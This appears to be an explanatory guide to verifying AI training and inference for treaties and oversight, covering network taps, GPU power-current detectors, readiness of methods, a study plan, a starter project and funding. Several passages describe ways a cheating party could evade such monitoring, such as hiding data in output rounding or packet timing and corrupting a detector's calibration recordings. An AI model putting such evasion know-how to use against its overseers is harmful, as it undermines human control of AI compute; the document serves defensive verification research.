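Cankaya proposes a system in which each side trusts only its own chips. Recorders on the network cables, called taps, hash the traffic and send the verifier only the hashes, while the prover keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the prover loads the matching data into a sealed cluster in the prover's own building. The cluster repeats the computation and reports whether the results match and comply with the rules.

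The cluster contains at least three sets of computers from separate supply chains: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. All three receive the same data, and a verdict is released only if all the sets agree. Fast commercial AI chips can do the heavy calculations even if nobody trusts them. A simpler, more secure device gives them the inputs but withholds the prover's claimed result, so they can't copy it.

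*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a tap for the cables between a data centre and the outside world. The verifier's device handles the prover's secrets, so an optical splitter made of fused glass fibres gives the prover a copy of everything the device sends. The prover calculates the same hashes and checks that the device sent nothing else.

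The verifier needs protection too, because a prover could smuggle out the results of secret work in the timing of data packets or in spare fields of their headers. The device therefore sends packets on a fixed schedule and overwrites the spare fields with random numbers. It makes each random number by combining one number from each side. Both sides commit to their numbers before either reveals its own, so neither controls the result.

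The biggest remaining leak is in the text that AI models produce. Small rounding differences can change the output, so a prover could pass off deliberate changes as rounding and hide about 0.1 bits of data per token. In a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this is 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Making the output exactly repeatable would stop this leak. Nobody has built the device yet, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

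This tap records only what enters and leaves the data centre, so a prover could still train a secret model inside and keep it there. To see the training itself, the verifier would need taps on the internal cables, which carry far more data. At 100 gigabytes a second, one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would have to record only a sample of the traffic. The verifier would also have to work out which bytes belong to which part of the calculation, and this mapping depends on the settings of Nvidia's communication software. Baker and colleagues say that confirming from such recordings that a cluster ran only the declared code is an unsolved problem.

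### Measuring the chips from outside

Physical sensors reveal less about the prover's secrets, and the verifier can own them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether a current probe can detect training on a GPU that is supposed to be idle or running finished models.

Kimpson clamped the probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity while it ran a language model with 168 million weights. A detection program learned to recognize permitted work and flagged anything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. Kimpson tried to hide training in five ways, including alternating it with permitted work, running both at once, and varying the timing of the steps. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training.

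In a continuous test, the detector raised an alarm when it flagged three of five consecutive windows. It caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, which lasted between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, with a median delay of 3 seconds. Earlier studies used programs that learned from labelled examples of training and other work. Kimpson reports that these programs were 97% to 98% accurate overall, but detection fell as low as 43% for a trick not among the examples.

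There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The rate is also very uncertain, because the GPU was idle for all but half an hour of that time. The true rate while it is running a model could be as high as 6.3 an hour.

A prover could also corrupt the recordings of permitted work. The program uses some of them to learn what is normal and others to set its alarm threshold. When Kimpson left idle time out of the first set but kept it in the second, the threshold rose and the program missed all 188 episodes, with no sign of a fault. Adding 90 seconds of training to the second set hid the training that most resembled permitted work. The program still flagged ordinary training, so testing it with ordinary training would not have exposed the problem. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recordings,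 then test the program with training that is hidden as well as a cheat would hide it.

The result comes from one GPU and a tiny model, and Kimpson didn't let the cheating strategies adapt to the detector. An alarm means only that the GPU ran something undeclared, which could be a climate simulation rather than training. The method therefore suits a data centre that claims not to train models. If a company openly trains models there, the verifier can't use this test to learn which data the company used or how large the model was.

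### How ready the methods are

| Method | What it can show | What the verifier must trust | Cost | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Sampled steps followed the committed procedure | The public checking program and the network recorders | Projected at 2–10% of training | Design with a few measured parts |
| Attestation | A chip ran approved software | The chip's designer, factory and key manager | Replacement of insecure chips | On sale, but unsuited to the largest runs |
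| Recording and re-running | Sampled traffic matches the declared work | Its own devices and the physical security of the site | Target of under 10% of hardware cost, ideally under 1% | Design |
| Current measurement | A chip's activity resembles declared work | Its own probe and the reference recordings | Up to one sensor per chip | Tested on one GPU |

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring and controlling AI hardware as deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. Inspections and coarse power monitoring are deployable now. The mechanisms that treaties need most are among the least mature. Ansari names counters built into chips to measure computation, cryptographic proof of training, and hardware that blocks forbidden use, all of which still need research and development. Ansari cites one estimate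 that mechanisms built into chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, then another 4 years to get into enough data centres.

For now, much of the practical work is on inference, the running of a finished model. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes proving which model is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Such a proof would let a customer or auditor confirm that a company is using the version that outsiders tested, and would let the company detect tampering by its own staff. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that ties a model's outputs to a specific set of weights.

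Inference is also easier to isolate than training. Cankaya estimates that taps could surround a group of a few hundred chips, so that the heaviest traffic stays inside and mostly text and files cross the boundary. For training, the boundary might have to enclose the entire cluster. A verifier can check one answer from a model without knowing anything about the next, whereas a false step anywhere in a training run changes all the weights that follow. Proof that a company is running a particular model also does not show how the company trained it, so applying the EU's threshold would still depend on the company's own figures.

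## Learning the skills and finding the work

Many of the open problems in training verification require knowledge from more than one academic subject. A cryptographer who wants to prove what a GPU calculated has to learn how the GPU rounds numbers. A machine-learning engineer who wants to know whether two sets of weights differ because of rounding or fraud has to work out how someone could fake the weights. Few degrees cover all of this, so most newcomers have to fill gaps on their own.

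### An order of study

**Training** comes first, because a verifier needs to know what an honest run looks like. Andrej Karpathy's four-hour video *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (124M)* (2024) builds a small language model from an empty file. The "Reproducibility" page in the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used training library, explains the settings that make calculations repeatable. Learners can test themselves by training for 1,000 steps on two rented machines with the same type of GPU, with the goal of getting the same hash of the final weights. They can then change the version of one library and find the first step, if any, at which the results differ.

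**Cryptography** is next. *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography* by Dan Boneh and Victor Shoup, free online, covers hashes, signatures and commitments. Justin Thaler's *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (2022) covers interactive proofs, in which a verifier checks a large computation by asking the prover random questions. A good exercise is to write a Merkle tree, then the sum-check protocol from Thaler's book, then a prover that claims a false sum. The protocol lets a verifier check the sum of a polynomial over a huge number of inputs while evaluating it at only one point. For a polynomial with five variables, degree 2 in each, and arithmetic modulo 101, the verifier should accept a false sum at most 10/101 of the time, or about 10%. If it accepts clearly more often than that over a few hundred trials, it has a bug.

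In **machine-learning security**, the main skill is writing a threat model, a statement of what the opponent wants, knows and can do. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), by Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues, shows how to recover memorised text from GPT-2. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, shows that thirteen published defences fail against attacks designed for each of them. The test for this stage is to calculate memorisation scores for your own checkpoints, then forge a training transcript that passes a check you designed.

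**Hardware** includes networks, physical measurement and secure boot, in which a chip refuses to start software that lacks an approved signature. Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering* (third edition, 2020) gives the background, and *The Hardware Hacking Handbook* (2021), by Jasper van Woudenberg and Colin O'Flynn, has practical exercises. Another exercise is to have a friend hide short training runs among ordinary use of a finished model, then try to find them with a current probe on the power cable. This exercise should exclude power readings from the GPU's own software, because a real prover would control that software.

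The last subject is **inspections and treaties**. Allan Krass's *Verification: How Much Is Enough?* (1985) is an older book on arms control, and Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) applies that history to AI. One exercise is to write a three-page inspection procedure for one data centre, specifying who may enter, what they may take away, and what happens in the month after a hash fails to match. The procedure can't automatically treat a mismatch as a violation, because hardware faults in large runs can also cause one. Another person can then play the data centre's lawyer and look for ways to use the draft to delay an inspection.

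A cryptographer can skip Boneh and Shoup, and perhaps Thaler, but needs extra time for floating-point arithmetic. A machine-learning engineer can skip Karpathy's video but should still do the exercise, because ordinary work rarely requires exact repetition. A hardware engineer can skip most of the hardware stage. Few people in any of these jobs will already know how arms inspections work.

### A starter project

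Two people can rehearse most of this on a model the size of GPT-2. One is the prover and the other the verifier.

1. **Agree on the claim.** For example: "These weights came from 18,000 training steps on these 8.8 billion tokens and no other data."
2. **Commit to the data.** The prover cuts the text into about 8.6 million passages of 1,024 tokens and builds a Merkle tree over them. Opening one passage later takes 24 hashes. The prover hashes the root together with a chosen number to get the seed that sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Before training, the verifier receives the root, the seed, the chosen number, a hash of the code and a list of software versions.
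3. **Rehearse.** Both people run the same 100 steps on sample data and compare hashes. If these differ, they find out why before paying for the full run.
4. **Train.** The prover saves a checkpoint at the start and after every 1,000 steps. Each one must include the optimiser's running averages as well as the weights, or the verifier can't resume from it. That makes about 1.5 gigabytes per checkpoint and 28 gigabytes in all. When training ends, the prover sends the verifier a hash of every checkpoint.
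5. **Check.** Only now does the verifier choose what to inspect. The verifier recreates the starting weights, runs the memorisation test on 1% of the data, and re-runs three of the 18 segments: the one where the weights moved furthest and two at random.
6. **Cheat.** Using a much smaller model to save money, the prover prepares ten honest transcripts and ten forged ones in random order. The forgeries should include skipped data, secret extra data and two runs glued together. The verifier has to sort them.

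The 2023 experiments by Choi and colleagues used four A40 GPUs. Training the 124-million-parameter model on 8.8 billion tokens takes about 6.5×10^18 FLOP (6 × parameters × tokens). At 30% of peak speed, four A40s would need about ten hours and one H100 about six. If an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent, training costs about $18 and re-running three segments adds $3. In 2024 Karpathy trained a model of this size on 10 billion tokens for about $20. Failed attempts will probably cost more than the successful run, so $100 to $200 is a safer budget.

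Anyone setting the tolerance should measure honest repetitions on every type of machine the verifier might use, then fix the tolerance before looking at any forgery. A common mistake is to measure only on the machine that did the training. Two runs on that machine may match exactly, which puts the tolerance at zero, and a verifier with a different GPU then accuses an honest prover because of ordinary rounding differences. Loosening the tolerance after seeing the results may let a forger through.

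Beginners also tend to claim security against opponents they never tested. Even if the verifier catches all ten forgeries, the true miss rate for forgeries of that kind could be as high as 26% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). The result also doesn't show whether the verifier would catch a forger who has studied the checks and designs a transcript to pass them. A good write-up therefore lists the attacks the pair tried, how much the forger knew and how much computation the forger could use. It also notes that the project did not test secrecy, because the verifier saw all the data.

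### What AI's advances in cryptography change

The project depends on a hash function, and real systems also need digital signatures and encryption. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

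A learner therefore can't look up which tools to avoid, but some look safer than others. A week before the statement, Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, argued that new mathematics is more likely to threaten RSA and elliptic curves, two common bases for signatures, than hash functions such as SHA-256, which have much less mathematical structure to exploit. Lattices, the basis of several post-quantum schemes, also have a lot of structure, and Cook saw no reason why they should be immune.

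AI has already found an attack serious enough to end one lattice scheme's candidacy as a standard. The signature scheme HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Birch (2026) reports in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, working largely alone for about 60 hours, found a hidden symmetry in it. For the smallest test version, this reduced the work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme.

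Training records are especially exposed to future breaks in cryptography because they may have to stay secret and trustworthy for years. If someone steals an encrypted transcript today and the encryption fails in 2030, the thief can read the company's data and weights. If a signature scheme fails, anyone can forge a signed record and backdate it. Provers can reduce the risk of forgery by publishing hashes in several places now and re-signing old records with a new scheme before the original one becomes unsafe.

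*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) recommends systems that can adapt and keys large enough to withstand better attacks. Goldwasser, who helped invent zero-knowledge proofs, co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the advice is sensible for a beginner too. In the starter project, following it means storing the name of the hash function next to each hash, so that the pair can replace the function later. For zero-knowledge proofs, it means learning which systems need elliptic curves and which need only hashes.

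A newcomer is unlikely to beat the best AI models at finding weaknesses in standard algorithms. Newcomers have more opportunity to contribute to work that requires access to machines and people, such as testing recorders in a data centre or agreeing on what counts as a violation.

### Who does the work

The University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, a nearby AI research centre, produced much of the early work, including Proof-of-Learning. Members of the group later published attacks on it in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023). Daniel Kang's lab at the University of Illinois is speeding up zero-knowledge proofs of a model's outputs. Researchers at the Sorbonne in Paris also work on verification. *AViD Workshop 2026* lists further groups at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which want to extend zero-knowledge proofs to the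 amount of computation used in training.

Mauricio Baker at RAND, a US research organisation, has proposed checking what a data centre is doing by requiring proof of what is in its memory, or proof that the memory has been erased. Anjay Friedman, also at RAND, works on secure logs of a model's inputs and outputs. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative studies how verification could support international agreements. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) works on system designs and treaty mechanisms. OpenMined builds software for confidential audits.

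Engineers who want to build equipment have fewer choices. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot system at Amodo, a British hardware engineering firm, that records network traffic from a rack of Nvidia H200s and recomputes samples of the work. The company is also developing power analysis and ways to prove that a machine has wiped its memory. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods. The site is a good place to learn what real attacks look like because that team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes.

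Amodo, Lucid and RAND were hiring in May 2026. Amodo's undated advertisement, *AI Verification*, invites general applications from firmware and machine-learning engineers, governance researchers and technical writers for the company's offices in Sheffield and London. The Singapore AI Safety Hub also advertised for an engineer to build verification prototypes, but Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* gives a deadline of 30 September.

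### Programmes and funding

Most of the opportunities announced at the May workshop have closed, and fellowships tend to recruit several months ahead. ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, has a technical AI governance stream that explicitly includes verification. *MATS Residency Winter 2027* (Waudo, 2026) and *IAPS AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* (Chishti, 2026) announced two other calls in late summer. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) invites people to register interest in future rounds (GovAI, *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up*, 2026).

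| Programme | Offer | Status or latest date |
|---|---|---|
| ERA | 10 weeks, £10,000 | Closed for the round starting 18 January 2027 |
| MATS | Funded AI safety research residency | Winter 2027 call announced in August 2026 |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) | 3 months, $18,000–$24,000 | Spring 2027 call announced in September 2026 |
| GovAI | Supervised research project | Interest form available in October 2026 |
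| Workshop organisers' research grants | Fast funding for verification research | Closed 8 June 2026 |
| Cambridge summer hackathon | One week of projects and pitches to funders | Closed 7 June 2026 |
| Coefficient Giving incubator | Help to start or join an organisation | Closed 16 June 2026 |
| Institute for Progress | $10,000 for a winning proposal, plus help finding funding | Running in May 2026, no deadline given |

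Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* has closed too. In December 2026, the most practical steps are to register with GovAI, send Amodo a general application, and ask MATS and IAPS about their next rounds. A finished starter project would strengthen any of these applications. *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* (2022) also suggests emailing researchers who have written relevant papers, which is easier with a result to show them.

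That post cites one expert's estimate that 8 to 15 full-time equivalents were doing technical AI governance work aimed at large-scale risks. The workshop in May 2026 drew more than 100 people. The field has almost certainly grown, but comparing these numbers doesn't show by how much. The estimate covered forecasting, technical standards and information security as well as verification, and it counted two half-time workers as one person. The workshop figure covers all attendees, including people who spend most of their time on other things, and the workshop took place alongside a major security conference. Neither figure measures how many people work full-time on verifying training.

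### The case for and against entering

Demand for the work became much more visible on 28 July 2026, when employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world control the pace of automated AI development. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures by early August. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has discussed building such tools with the White House, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). The statement asks for the option to slow down but doesn't commit any company to slowing down, accepting inspections or paying for the research.

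Amodo argues that the tools have to exist before governments need them, and points to nuclear arms control. The United States began Project Vela, a research programme on detecting nuclear tests, in 1959, four years before the first test ban treaty. That treaty left out underground tests, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. In 1974 they signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests, but it did not enter into force until 1990, after American and Soviet scientists had measured explosions at each other's test sites. These cases support Amodo's argument, although Amodo earns money from building the equipment. They also show that a working method can exist for many years before governments reach an agreement.

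In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution, doubts that any method will be good enough. Koonin points out that nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants and uranium, whereas anyone can copy a model's weights in seconds. Koonin also argues that training a model with 70 billion weights on rented chips looks the same from outside as forecasting the weather. If AI brings military advantages, governments will have strong reasons to cheat on any agreement.

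Koonin overstates the technical problem for the largest training runs, which need sites that satellites can often identify. Kimpson's current probe could also distinguish training from the permitted work on one GPU. But it can't identify an unexpected program, and nobody has a good way to find small runs on undeclared chips. Better engineering won't remove a government's reasons to cheat, either. Koonin still accepts that domestic oversight can make companies more transparent and accountable, so someone who is convinced by the doubts about treaties could work on checking companies' claims under laws such as the EU's AI Act.

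The tools could also be misused. A recorder that checks a training run could help a government spy on a company's customers, and an expensive inspection regime could protect large developers from smaller rivals. Altman wants governments to control the tools for pacing AI, but that is reassuring only if courts or legislatures can control those governments. Before taking a job, an engineer should ask who will receive the results, who can expand what the system monitors, and whether the employer will publish a test that the system fails.
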